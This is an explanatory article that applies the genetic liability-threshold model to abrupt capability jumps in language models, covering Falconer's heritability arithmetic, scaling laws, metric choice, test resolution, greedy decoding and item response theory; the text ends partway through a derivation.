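# The liability-threshold model and abrupt capability jumps in language models

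## What are the liability-threshold model and an abrupt capability jump?

The liability-threshold model is a statistical model from genetics. It explains a trait that a person or animal either has or lacks, such as a disease, by a continuous quantity called the *liability*, which nobody observes directly. Many causes, some inherited and some not, add up to an individual's liability, and the trait appears when this liability exceeds a fixed value, the *threshold*. Geneticists developed the model between the 1930s and the 1960s and still use it widely. Heyne, Ludwig and Schmidt (2026) use it in *Polygenic scores as modifiers in Mendelian diseases* to explain why some carriers of a harmful gene variant fall ill while others stay healthy.

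Researchers have reported abrupt capability jumps in large language models, the AI systems that produce text by predicting it piece by piece. On certain tasks, small models and somewhat larger ones fail almost every time, but a still larger one succeeds on most attempts. AI researchers call this *emergence*. In both fields, a gradually changing cause seems to have a sudden effect.

### Wright's guinea pigs

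Guinea pigs normally have four toes on each front foot and three on each hind foot. In 1906 the Harvard geneticist William Castle found a pup with a fourth toe, without bone or muscle, on a hind foot. Within a few generations of selective breeding he had a stock with complete extra toes. Nautilus' *Evolution and Guinea Pig Toes* (2025) describes how Castle's student Sewall Wright took over the care of this stock. In 1915 Wright moved to the US Bureau of Animal Industry to analyse a long inbreeding experiment, in which the Bureau maintained 23 family lines by mating brothers with sisters.

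After enough generations of inbreeding, the animals within a line are nearly identical genetically. If genes alone decided the number of toes, every animal in a line should have the same number, but they did not. Jenkins (2024) recounts in *How do stochastic processes and genetic threshold effects explain incomplete penetrance* that the extra toe appeared in several strains, at a rate that differed between strains.

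In 1934, Wright proposed that the causes of the extra toe act on a continuous quantity, and that an animal grows the toe if this quantity passes a threshold. A strain's genes set its average, and other influences move each animal above or below that average. Wright suggested that these included the animal's position in the uterus, differences in fetal blood supply, and "the intangible sort of causes to which the word chance is applied". A strain whose average is far below the threshold almost never produces an animal with the extra toe, while a strain whose average is close to it produces some animals with the toe and some without.

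Wright may not have been the first to think of a threshold. *Phenotypic heterogeneity in human genetic diseases* credits the idea to Richard Goldschmidt in 1927. But Wright had the inbred lines, which hold the genes nearly constant and so expose the variation that is not genetic.

### Falconer's model of disease

Human families are not inbred lines, so geneticists needed an account of how genes produce smooth variation in a mixed population before they could apply the idea to people. Ronald Fisher had supplied one in 1918. *The case against simplistic genetic explanations of evolution* describes how he used human height to show mathematically that the contributions of many separate genes can add up to a continuous trait. In the early 1960s, the British geneticist Cedric Carter combined this account with the threshold to explain pyloric stenosis, a narrowing of the stomach's outlet in infants.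 In *The inheritance of liability to certain diseases*, Falconer (1965) credited Carter with the concepts and turned them into a method of measurement.

Falconer chose the word "liability" with care. Susceptibility would have meant only a person's inborn tendency, whereas liability also takes in outside circumstances. For an infectious disease it includes both the state of a person's immune defences and the amount of exposure to the germ. In the notation that geneticists now use,

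L = G + E, and the disease occurs when L > T,

where L is the liability, G the sum of the genetic contributions, E the sum of the environmental ones, and T the threshold. The *incidence* is the share of a stated population in which the outcome occurs. Dahlqwist, Magnusson and colleagues (2019), in *On the relationship between the heritability and the attributable fraction*, take G and E to be independent and normal, with mean zero and variances σ²(G) and σ²(E). Liability is then normal too, and

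incidence = P(L > T) = Φ(−T / √(σ²(G) + σ²(E))),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The genetic share of the total variance, σ²(G) / (σ²(G) + σ²(E)), is the *heritability* of the liability.

The model assumes that liability follows a bell curve because it is the sum of many small contributions. Suppose that 100 genes affect a trait and that each independently has an even chance of adding one unit of liability or none. The totals cluster around 50, and about 96 people in 100 have between 40 and 60 units. If the trait requires more than 60 units, fewer than 2 people in 100 have it. More generally, by the central limit theorem, the sum of many small independent contributions approximately follows a normal distribution as long as none of them dominates.

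Falconer relied less on that argument than one might expect. He treated the normal curve as a choice of scale. Because nobody can measure liability directly, one can choose a scale on which its values in a population are normally distributed. This excludes only cases where liability is discontinuous, as it is when one major gene causes the disease. Comparing two groups requires a stronger assumption, that liability has the same spread in both groups when measured on the same scale.

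Given that assumption, we can calculate a population's average liability, relative to the threshold, from the incidence of the disease. Falconer illustrated this with two populations that share a fixed threshold. In the first, 5% of people have the disease, so the average person is 1.6 standard deviations below the threshold. In the second, 20% have it, so the average person is 0.8 below. A shift of 0.8 standard deviations therefore quadruples the incidence, although most people in both populations are healthy.

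Carter's figures for pyloric stenosis show how this translation can be used to estimate heritability. The condition affected 0.5% of boys in the general population, which puts the threshold 2.576 standard deviations above their mean liability. It affected about 5% of the brothers and sons of affected boys, which puts the threshold 1.642 standard deviations above the mean for these relatives. Their mean liability was therefore 0.934 higher than that of boys in general. Affected boys themselves averaged 2.892 above the general mean, so their male relatives shared 0.934 / 2.892, or about 0.32, of their excess. Brothers, fathers and sons share half their genes, so doubling this figure gives a heritability of roughly 65%.

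In the same data, girls had the condition far less often than boys, at 0.1%, yet 17% of the brothers and sons of affected girls had it, more than three times the rate for the brothers and sons of affected boys. A threshold explains this pattern. If girls have a lower average liability, an affected girl is further above the average for her sex than an affected boy is for his, so she tends to carry more genetic risk, which her relatives share. Falconer obtained four heritability estimates from the different pairings of sexes, ranging from about 65% to 97%, and combined them into 79%. He thought they agreed reasonably well, which is a little generous given their standard errors of 8 to 13 points.

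Breeders can also shift liability on purpose, as Castle did. *Selective breeding modifies mef2ca mutant incomplete penetrance* describes a 2019 experiment on zebrafish with a mutation that makes misplaced bone grow in only some carriers. Selection produced one strain in which the bone was common and another in which it was rare. The researchers converted the incidences as Falconer had and found that the strains differed by 2.6 standard deviations of liability.

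In people, causes add up most clearly when a strong cause combines with many weak ones. Heyne and colleagues report Finnish data on women who carry a harmful variant of the gene *CHEK2*, which raises the risk of breast cancer. A polygenic score sums the small effects of common variants across the genome. Carriers in the lowest tenth of that score had a 9% lifetime risk of breast cancer, and those in the highest tenth had a 59% risk. The rare variant brings a woman part of the way to the threshold, and her other genes and her circumstances largely determine whether she crosses it.

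Although the liability is continuous, the disease itself is real and discrete. An infant with pyloric stenosis has a blocked stomach, and Falconer remarked that nobody can grade the healthy majority by how normal they are. Biologists have observed a continuous quantity and a discrete outcome together in single cells. Jenkins describes an experiment on fission yeast in which researchers built a sensor for the activity of the enzymes that drive cell division, then recorded that activity in hundreds of cells along with whether each had divided. No cell divided below a certain level of activity, and the proportion of divided cells climbed steeply above it.

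However, people set some thresholds themselves. Heyne and colleagues describe the threshold for a medical condition as a clinical cutoff above which a doctor assigns the diagnosis. This is literally true of high blood pressure, where committees choose the number. The arithmetic relating liability to incidence is the same whether a threshold is biological or chosen, so incidences alone cannot show which kind it is.

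### Scale, loss and scaling laws

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts text better. *Scale* refers to the number of parameters, the amount of training text, and the *training compute*, which is the number of elementary arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used in training. These three usually increase together.

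The *loss* measures how badly a model predicts. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The usual loss, cross-entropy, averages the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. If that probability is one half, the loss at that point is 0.69; if it is one quarter, the loss is 1.39. The loss is continuous, and any small improvement in the probabilities lowers it.

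The loss also falls predictably. Each tenfold increase in training compute cuts it by roughly the same percentage, a regularity researchers call a *scaling law*. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) cites such curves spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. A laboratory can therefore train a few small models and estimate the loss of a much larger one before paying to train it.

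### Emergent abilities

Because the loss changes so predictably with scale, performance on some individual tasks was surprising. Wei and colleagues collected dozens of cases and defined an ability as emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger ...", a definition that most later work adopted. On a graph of performance against scale, such an ability stays near random guessing up to some critical scale and then rises well above it. They added that nobody could have predicted the rise by extending the curve from the smaller models.

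The "critical threshold" that Wei and colleagues describe is a level of *scale*, while the threshold in Falconer's model is a level of liability. The two would coincide only if scale were the sole contributor to liability, and they gave reasons to doubt that it is. They noted that better training data may allow an ability to emerge at a smaller scale, and they suggested treating emergence as a function of many correlated variables.

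Arithmetic is the standard example of an abrupt capability jump. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 in several sizes. On three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, the smaller versions scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute. Scores then rose sharply starting with the 13-billion-parameter version, which had taken about 2 × 10²² operations to train. Google's LaMDA model family showed the same pattern but needed about 10²³ operations. For three-digit addition alone, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports 1% correct at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. The last step looks abrupt, but it covers a thirteenfold increase in size with no model in between.

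Another of their cases shows how badly such a flat stretch could mislead. In the Word in Context test, a model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without the architectural changes they had proposed.

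Wei and colleagues recognized early on that scoring might partly explain the jumps. Under *exact match*, a model gets 1 if its whole answer is right and 0 otherwise, so it can get more and more of the digits right and still score 0. On six tasks, they found that the loss for the correct answers improved even among small models whose scores had not changed. They still considered scoring an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right, and because they could not use the improving loss to predict the scale at which the score would rise sharply.

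Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues later went much further, arguing that the choice of metric creates the jumps. When Quanta Magazine (2024) covered their criticism, Alex Tamkin of the AI company Anthropic agreed in part but objected that some jumps persist under *continuous metrics*, scores that change gradually with a model's probabilities. As of 2026 the dispute remains open, although few now think one explanation fits every case. The survey by Berti and colleagues describes some jumps that become gradual under continuous metrics, others that remain abrupt, and recent experiments in which some training runs succeed while others of the same size fail.

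The word "emergence" has caused some of the confusion because it has two meanings. CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes its meaning for language models from an older one in the study of complex systems, where it applies to any system that one cannot explain by looking only at its parts. Every neural network is emergent in that older sense, whether or not its test scores ever jump. "Abrupt jump" is the plainer term for performance that stays near zero or chance over a range of scale and then rises steeply.

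### The comparison and where it comes from

The genetic model can be applied to the GPT-3 figures by treating addition problems as the population and correct answers as the cases, then converting the incidences with Falconer's table. At 1% correct, the average liability is 2.3 standard deviations below the threshold; at 8% it is 1.4 below, and at 80% it is 0.8 above. Average liability therefore rises by about 0.8 standard deviations per doubling of the number of parameters over the first interval and 0.6 over the second. The apparent jump from 8% to 80% is, if anything, the slower rise on the liability scale. This makes the model appealing, but the conversion works for any percentages, and it does not show that a language model contains a quantity that behaves this way.

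One question is whether abrupt jumps in language models arise the way diseases do in Falconer's model, when a smoothly changing liability crosses a threshold. Another is how that explanation differs from the view that the jumps result from how the models are scored.

No published work appears to apply the liability-threshold model to language models by name. Gwern Branwen writes about both genetics and AI and hosts a copy of Falconer's paper on his website, but no passage in which he makes the connection has come to light. The nearest thing is a comment on one of his posts on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. The commenter proposes as a null hypothesis that a model may improve smoothly inside without a matching rise in accuracy, because an answer earns a point only when the correct option has the highest probability. This describes a continuous quantity with a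 cutoff, but without the genetic vocabulary. Research on testing uses a similar structure called *item response theory*, in which the chance of a right answer depends on the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. Equating any of these ideas with Falconer's liability is an inference that still needs an argument.

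## How does a smooth rise become a sudden jump?

Falconer compared two populations with different average liabilities. Lining up many such populations in order of their average gives a curve, and for language models training compute, C, can supply the order. Suppose that average liability rises by a fixed amount, a, with every tenfold increase in compute:

average liability = a·log C + b,

where the logarithm is to base 10 and b stands for whatever the models in a family share, such as their training data. Individual outcomes vary around this average. If that variation, the noise, is normal with standard deviation σ, and the outcome occurs when liability exceeds the threshold T, then

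incidence = Φ((a·log C + b − T) / σ).

The numerator is how far the average is above the threshold. Dividing by σ expresses that distance in standard deviations, and Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts it into the share of outcomes that cross the threshold, which rises continuously with the average.

Some evidence supports the straight line. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, condensed the scores of 77 models on standard tests into a few composite measures. The main one, which they interpret as general capability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models. Within each model family, it rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9). Many families come in only three to five sizes, so this fit is weaker evidence than it seems. To predict performance on a harder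 task from capability, they used the same kind of equation as above, with a logistic S-curve in place of Φ.

### What makes the curve steep

Incidence is 10% when the average is 1.28σ below the threshold and 90% when it is 1.28σ above, so the average must rise by 2.56σ to take incidence from 10% to 90%. The average rises by *a* with each tenfold increase in compute, so this takes 2.56σ/*a* tenfold increases.

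If a = 1 and σ = 0.2, the rise takes about half of a tenfold step, or 3.3 times the compute. If σ = 1 instead, it takes just over two and a half tenfold steps, or about 370 times the compute. Average liability grows at the same rate in both cases.

| Compute, relative to the point of 50% incidence | Incidence if σ = 0.2 | Incidence if σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | effectively 0 | 2.3% |
| 1/10 | 0.00003% | 16% |
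| about 1/3 | 0.6% | 31% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| about 3 times | 99.4% | 69% |
| 10 times | over 99.99% | 84% |

Most people would call the rise in the middle column an abrupt jump. The largest model in Google's LaMDA family took about 170,000 times as much compute as the smallest. On a chart of that family with a logarithmic compute axis, the rise from 10% to 90% would take up a tenth of the width.

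Less noise makes the change more abrupt. If every outcome had exactly the average liability, all of them would cross the threshold at the same moment. Noise makes some cross earlier and others later, so the rise is more gradual.

Geneticists have used this curve since the 1970s to work out a person's risk from their genes alone. *Inequality in genetic cancer risk suggests bad genes rather than bad luck* (Stensrud and Valberg, 2017) applies it to 15 cancers. The horizontal axis is genetic liability, and the noise is everything else that affects liability. If total liability has a standard deviation of 1 and heritability is h², the noise has a standard deviation of √(1 − h²). At the paper's heritability figure of 57% for prostate cancer, risk climbs from 10% to 90% over 1.7 units of genetic liability. For head and neck cancers, with a heritability of 9%, the same climb takes 2.4 units. At a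 heritability of 100%, the curve would be a vertical step.

For language models, one source of noise is that some test questions are harder than others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted logistic curves to the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests). Each benchmark's slope depends on how widely its tasks differ in difficulty. On the paper's scale, the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year. At that pace, a benchmark with a slope of 4 would take two years to go from 10% to 90%, and one with a slope of 16 would take six months. Someone who watched only the second benchmark might conclude that progress had suddenly sped up.

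The curve's position depends on quantities that don't affect its steepness. Incidence reaches 50% when log C = (T − b)/a, so raising b moves the whole curve to the left without changing its shape. With a = 1, adding 0.3 to b halves the compute a model needs. Wei and colleagues report a possible example. On 14 tasks, the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models scored close to chance, while a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat chance despite having used less compute than either. They suggest better training data and architectural differences as possible reasons.

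Because only the difference between b and T matters, we can't tell from incidence whether the liability rose or the threshold fell. This lets Pedersen, Agerbo and colleagues (2022), in *Accounting for age of onset and family history improves power*, keep each person's liability constant for life and lower the threshold as people age. In their illustration, 1% of people have a disorder at age 15 and 10% have it at age 80, so the threshold falls from 2.33 to 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. Keeping the threshold at 2.33 and raising everyone's liability by 1.04 standard deviations would produce the same percentages. Ho and colleagues face the same ambiguity with their benchmarks, and resolve it by fixing one benchmark's difficulty at zero.

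### From incidence back to liability

The calculation also works in reverse, as it did for pyloric stenosis. Subtracting one entry in Falconer's table from another gives the gain in average liability between two incidences.

| Change in incidence | Rise on an ordinary chart | Gain in average liability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.09 points | 0.63 standard deviations |
| 0.1% to 1% | 0.9 points | 0.76 |
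| 1% to 10% | 9 points | 1.04 |
| 10% to 50% | 40 points | 1.28 |
| 16% to 84% | 68 points | 1.99 |

Raising incidence from 16% to 84% takes 2.6 times as large an increase in liability as raising it from 0.1% to 1%, but the rise looks about 75 times as tall on a chart. When a model family goes from 0.01% to 50%, roughly two thirds of its gain in liability comes before incidence reaches 10%. A model family can therefore improve steadily during a long flat stretch on the chart. If the scores in that stretch are all zero, however, there may have been no improvement at all, because a score of zero doesn't correspond to any finite liability.

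The conversion relies on two assumptions, and both could fail for language models.

One simplification is Falconer's equal spread, which here means that the noise stays the same as compute grows. Falconer (1967), in *The inheritance of liability to diseases with variable age of onset*, examined what happens when the spread changes. He was studying diabetes, which becomes more common with age, and pointed out that a higher incidence could come from a higher average liability, a wider spread, or both. He thought a constant spread very unrealistic for such a disease, since people accumulate different amounts of damage as they get older. The genetic model also leaves out interactions between genes, as Do, Hinds and colleagues (2012) state in *Comparison of Family History and SNPs for Predicting Risk of Complex Disease*.

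An increase in incidence from 1% to 10% could mean that the average rose by 1.04 standard deviations, or that the average stayed the same and the standard deviation grew by a factor of 1.8. But if the average stays below the threshold, a wider spread cannot raise incidence above 50%. So when a model family goes from near zero to 80%, as GPT-3 did on three-digit addition, its average must have crossed the threshold.

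The other assumption is the choice of *link function*, the curve that converts liability into the probability of the outcome. Stensrud and Valberg note that researchers usually cannot test whether liability is normally distributed. The normal and logistic curves are hard to tell apart in the middle but differ in the tails. If both are scaled to rise from 10% to 90% over the same distance, a group with an incidence of 0.1% on the normal curve has an incidence of 0.5% on the logistic curve. Going from 0.1% to 1% then takes a gain of 1.35 units on the logistic curve, compared with 0.76 on the normal curve, while the gain from 16% to 84% is nearly the same on both. Under either curve, small models improve a good deal while their scores look flat, but the size of that improvement depends on which curve is used, and researchers can seldom tell from the data which one is right.

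### What a 100-question test can detect

Suppose one model answers 0.1% of questions correctly and a larger one answers 1%. On a test of 100 questions, the smaller model has a 90% chance of getting none right, and the larger one has a 37% chance. About a third of the time, both score zero and the test does not show the tenfold improvement.

The usual error bars add to the problem because they shrink to zero when every answer is wrong, as if the test had established that the model can never succeed. Researchers commonly calculate them from √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the observed share of right answers and N is the number of questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, call this result "clearly not right" and recommend other formulas, including one that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. For 0 right out of 100, Wilson's 95% interval runs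 from 0 to 3.7%. The average liability could therefore be 1.8 standard deviations below the threshold or any distance further below it.

Many current tests are smaller than that. Bowyer and colleagues list AIME, which has 15 competition mathematics problems, and MLE Bench, which has 75 machine-learning contests. A model that fails all 15 AIME problems could still have a true success rate of 20%, according to Wilson's formula.

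The *resolution* of a test is the smallest success rate it can distinguish from zero. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) sets it at one divided by the number of questions. This is somewhat optimistic, since a model with a true success rate of 1% still gets every question wrong on a 100-question test more than a third of the time. For a 95% chance of at least one success from a model with success rate p, a test needs about 3/p questions, which is 300 for a rate of 1% and 3,000 for a rate of 0.1%. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more questions for two arithmetic tasks, every GPT-3 model they tested scored above chance.

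Another way to improve resolution is to ask the same question many times. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, let a model keep answering until it succeeded once or twice, up to a limit of about 100,000 attempts, and divided the successes by the attempts. Small models that ordinary tests would have scored at zero had success rates of around 1 in 100,000, which rose steadily with model size. On the normal scale, a rate of 1 in 100,000 puts the average 4.3 standard deviations below the threshold. An ordinary test would record no successes until the average had risen about half that distance.

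Hu and colleagues restrict their method to tasks on which random guessing scores zero, because guessing can hide a small ability on multiple-choice tests. A model that knows the answers to 1% of the questions on a four-option test and guesses the rest has an expected score of 25.75%, against 25% for pure guessing. On 100 questions, luck typically moves the score by more than 4 points in either direction. It would take about 13,000 questions to make the 0.75-point difference twice its standard error. A near-chance score on a multiple-choice test is therefore much weaker evidence of inability than a near-zero score on a test where the model has to write out the answer.

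### What gaps between model sizes add

Laboratories train only a few models of each kind, and each model gives a single point on the curve. These points are far apart in the compute figures that Wei and colleagues collected. GPT-3's largest version took 14 times the compute of the second largest. The steps between the three sizes of Google's PaLM are factors of 8 and 9. The largest Gopher model, from Google's DeepMind, took 43 times the compute of the next one down, and for DeepMind's Chinchilla the factor is 66.

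A rise that fits inside such a gap looks like a vertical line. With a = 1, the climb from 10% to 90% could fit inside Chinchilla's gap for any σ up to 0.7, which is closer to the gradual column of the first table than to the abrupt one. Wei and colleagues report that on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, the 7-billion-parameter versions of Gopher and Chinchilla did no better than guessing, while the largest versions did far better. They list the scale of emergence for both as 5 × 10²³ operations, which is the training compute of the first model in each family that succeeded. For Gopher, the climb could have started anywhere above about 10²² operations.

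GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition allow a rough estimate of how accuracy rises between two tested models. The two largest versions scored 8% and 80%, a gain of 2.25 standard deviations of liability over a 14-fold increase in compute. If the threshold curve holds, σ/a is about 0.5, and the rise from 10% to 90% takes a 20-fold increase in compute. A model halfway between those two versions in log compute would have scored about 39%.

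Two scores cannot test this estimate, because a threshold curve can be fitted to any two rising scores. The next smaller version offers a weak check. The curve predicts a score of 2.4% for it, and it scored 1%. That is close enough that the threshold explanation could still be right, but the lower part of the climb was steeper than the curve predicts. Three models are too few to tell whether the noise changed, the liability rose unevenly, or the normal curve is the wrong one.

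### Three meanings of "sudden"

Schaeffer and colleagues identify unpredictability and sharpness as the two defining properties of emergence in the literature. They describe a sharp transition as "seemingly" instantaneous, which covers both a steep curve and a discontinuous one. It helps to distinguish unpredictability, steepness and discontinuity, since a jump can be sudden in one sense and not in another.

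The threshold model produces a steep curve when σ is small relative to a. At the curve's steepest point, incidence rises by 0.4·a/σ per tenfold increase in compute. This rate can be very high, but it is finite, so the difference in incidence between two models shrinks as their compute gets closer. Two models that differ by 10% in compute differ in incidence by at most about 3 percentage points when σ/a = 0.5, and at most about 8 when σ/a = 0.2.

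At a true discontinuity, models on one side would fail and models on the other would succeed, however close they were in scale. The threshold model allows this only if there is no noise or if the liability itself jumps at some scale, much as one major gene can make it jump in a disease. The direct way to look for a discontinuity is to train more models of intermediate size, since no published chart with a 14-fold gap in scale can establish one.

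Whether a jump surprises forecasters depends on what they have measured. Ho and colleagues say that forecasting is especially hard before a model family reaches the steep part of the curve. For example, the original GPT and its successor GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, even though GPT-2 is much more capable. Ho and colleagues also suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since most models so far have scored near the bottom.

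On the threshold curve, a score of zero is weak evidence of how much more compute a model needs to reach a 50% success rate. Suppose a model scores 0 out of 100 and its true success rate is 3.7%, the top of Wilson's interval. If a = 1, it would need 2.3 times as much compute to reach 50% when σ = 0.2, and about 60 times as much when σ = 1. A forecaster who has only the zero can't tell which of these curves the model is on, or whether its true success rate is far below 3.7%.

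Yet steep curves need not be surprising. Ruan and colleagues pooled nearly 100 public models from different families, which gave them many more points along the capability scale than any single family would. Performance on several tasks that other researchers had described as emergent then followed a smooth S-curve, and results from models weaker than Llama 2 7B were enough to predict how stronger models would perform. A gradual rise can also be surprising if nobody tests for the ability until it is already common.

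## What would the liability be in a language model?

Incidence is a share of a population, so anyone applying the threshold model to language models must first decide what to count. Falconer counted infants. For language models, the candidates include repeated answers from one model to one question, the questions in a benchmark, and training runs that differ only in their *seed*, the random number that sets a run's starting weights and data order.

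| Population | Candidate liability | Source of noise | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers from one model to one question | The right answer's score minus its best rival's | The random draw by which the software picks each answer | Zero |
| Questions in a benchmark | The model's ability, plus noise | The random draw, and differences in difficulty between questions | Each question's difficulty |
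| Training runs that differ only in seed | How far a run has developed the skill when training ends | Starting weights and data order | The level at which the skill starts to work, or a pass mark that researchers choose |

Published mathematics already covers the first two populations, mostly under other names. The entry for training runs is more conjectural, because it is unclear what to measure inside a run. An abrupt jump in one population need not appear in another. For example, a model can go from always failing a question to always getting it right while its benchmark score barely changes.

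### Repeated answers to one question

At each step, a language model's network gives every possible next piece of text a score, called a *logit*. The software converts the logits into probabilities and picks a piece. One way to pick is *sampling*, which draws at random in proportion to the probabilities.

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, describe sampling as a threshold process. The sampler adds an independent random number to each logit, then picks the piece with the largest total. If the random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, a skewed curve, this gives exactly the same probabilities as ordinary sampling. They connect it to a 1927 theory by the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in which people compare things through noisy impressions. Other mechanisms would produce the same probabilities, so this is a choice of description,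 much as the normal curve was for Falconer.

Suppose there are two options, and let m be the right option's logit minus the wrong option's. The difference between two Gumbel variables follows a logistic curve, so

P(right) = P(m + noise > 0) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

Here m + noise is the liability and zero is the threshold. Falconer could only infer average liability from incidence, but anyone with access to the network can measure m directly. A 49% probability for the correct option corresponds to m = −0.04, and 51% to m = +0.04.

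Software often divides the logits by a number called the *temperature* before picking, which has the same effect as multiplying the noise by the temperature. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, likewise equate the noise scale in their statistical model with temperature. At a temperature of zero there is no noise, so the software always picks the most likely piece. Researchers call this *greedy decoding*.

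If further training moves the right option from 49% to 51%, the share of right answers changes as follows.

| Temperature | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 51% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.01 | 2% | 98% |
| 0 (greedy decoding) | 0% | 100% |

The network changes by the same small amount in every row. Sampled answers at temperature 1 improve by two points, while greedy answers flip from always wrong to always right. The threshold in greedy decoding is part of how the system behaves, so a user would see the flip even if nobody scored the answers.

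Greedy decoding, which picks the most likely output, suits all-or-nothing marking. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this is the best rule when all wrong outputs are equally bad, whereas sampling reproduces the frequencies that the model has learned. With more than two options, greedy decoding can pick the right one at a probability of 30%, provided every other option is less likely.

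Longer answers complicate this, because greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step and can miss the most likely whole answer. Suppose an answer starts with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. If A has two equally likely continuations and B has only one, each answer starting with A has a probability of 30% and the answer starting with B has a probability of 40%. Greedy decoding starts with A, so it misses the most likely answer.

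Greedy decoding and sampling often give similar total scores on real benchmarks. In *Beyond the Singular*, Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025) compared greedy answers with the average of 50 sampled answers per question. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the greedy score was lower on the reasoning test MuSR (24.8% against 29.0%), higher on the instruction-following test IFEval (74.5% against 71.1%) and almost the same on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro (46.2% against 46.1%). A threshold could produce this pattern because it raises the success rate to 1 on some questions and lowers it to 0 on others, and these effects partly cancel in the total.

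However, greedy decoding can cause failures as well as remove noise. In *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026), greedy and sampled scores differed by 12 to 18 points for a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, because greedy decoding made the model repeat itself endlessly. For Qwen2.5-Math, the scores differed by at most 1.7 points.

### A threshold for each question

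Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, extends the threshold from one question to many. Its simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

A test-taker whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. One unit more ability raises the chance to 73%, and one unit less lowers it to 27%.

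The two-parameter model adds a *discrimination* k, which sets how sharply a question separates weaker test-takers from stronger ones:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − δ))).

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) estimates k at about 2.45 for one of its questions. A model one unit above that question's difficulty has a 92% chance of getting it right, and a model one unit below has an 8% chance.

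*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applies the two-parameter model to safety tests, treating a safe response as a right answer. Within each of eight benchmarks, discrimination, k, was roughly ten times as high for the most discriminating prompts as for the least. The same rise in θ can therefore produce an abrupt change on one prompt and a gradual one on another.

For multiple-choice tests, a three-parameter item response model adds a floor for guessing, as in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026). Falconer's model has no such floor, because a person far below the threshold almost never has the disease.

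All these formulas use the logistic curve. The earliest version, which Frederic Lord proposed in 1952, used the normal curve instead, and it is a liability-threshold model. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Individual random effects model for differences in trait distribution among respondents*, derive it by supposing that a question's threshold varies from one occasion to the next around an average of δ, with standard deviation σ. The test-taker succeeds whenever θ exceeds the threshold, so

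P(right) = Φ((θ − δ) / σ).

This is Lord's formula with k = 1/σ. A highly discriminating question is one with little noise.

An equivalent version puts the noise on the test-taker's side and looks even more like Falconer's model. In *Interchangeability between factor analysis, logistic IRT, and normal ogive IRT*, Cho (2023) writes a test-taker's hidden score on a question as λθ + e, where θ is ability, λ is its weight, and e is everything else. The answer is right if this score reaches the question's threshold. In Falconer's L = G + E, the genetic part G corresponds to λθ and the environmental part E to e. If ability and the hidden score both have a variance of 1, λ² is the share of the score's variance that comes from ability, just as heritability is the share of liability's variance that comes from genes.

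Takane and de Leeuw's proof of this equivalence assumes that ability is normally distributed, but Cho's simulations gave almost the same results even when ability was far from normal. A suitably rescaled logistic curve also stays within about one percentage point of the normal one, although the relative difference is large in the tails.

Some psychologists already use the term from genetics. *Measurement Invariant but Non-Normal Treatment Responses in Guided Internet Psychotherapies* fits what it calls "liability-threshold models" to the individual items of depression and anxiety questionnaires. Getting from item response theory to Falconer's model takes only algebra, but whether one number can describe a language model's ability is an empirical question.

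There are reasons to doubt that a single ability score can serve as a model's liability. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) observes that models can differ systematically in which questions favour them, so it places models and questions on a two-dimensional map in addition to giving each model an overall score. The standard formulas also assume that, once we know a model's ability, its success on one question doesn't help predict its success on another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* warns that this can fail when two questions depend on the same additional factor. For example, if hundreds of addition problems all require carrying, a model that learns to carry may start to solve them all at about the same time.

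### Why equally hard questions produce the steepest jump

The score on a whole benchmark depends on how the difficulties of its questions are distributed. Suppose they follow a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, and that the noise in a single answer is normal with standard deviation σ. Pick a question at random and put it to the model once. The answer is right if

θ + noise − difficulty > 0.

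The left side has a mean of θ − μ. If the noise and the difficulty are independent, their variances add up to σ² + s². The expected score is therefore

incidence = Φ((θ − μ) / √(σ² + s²)).

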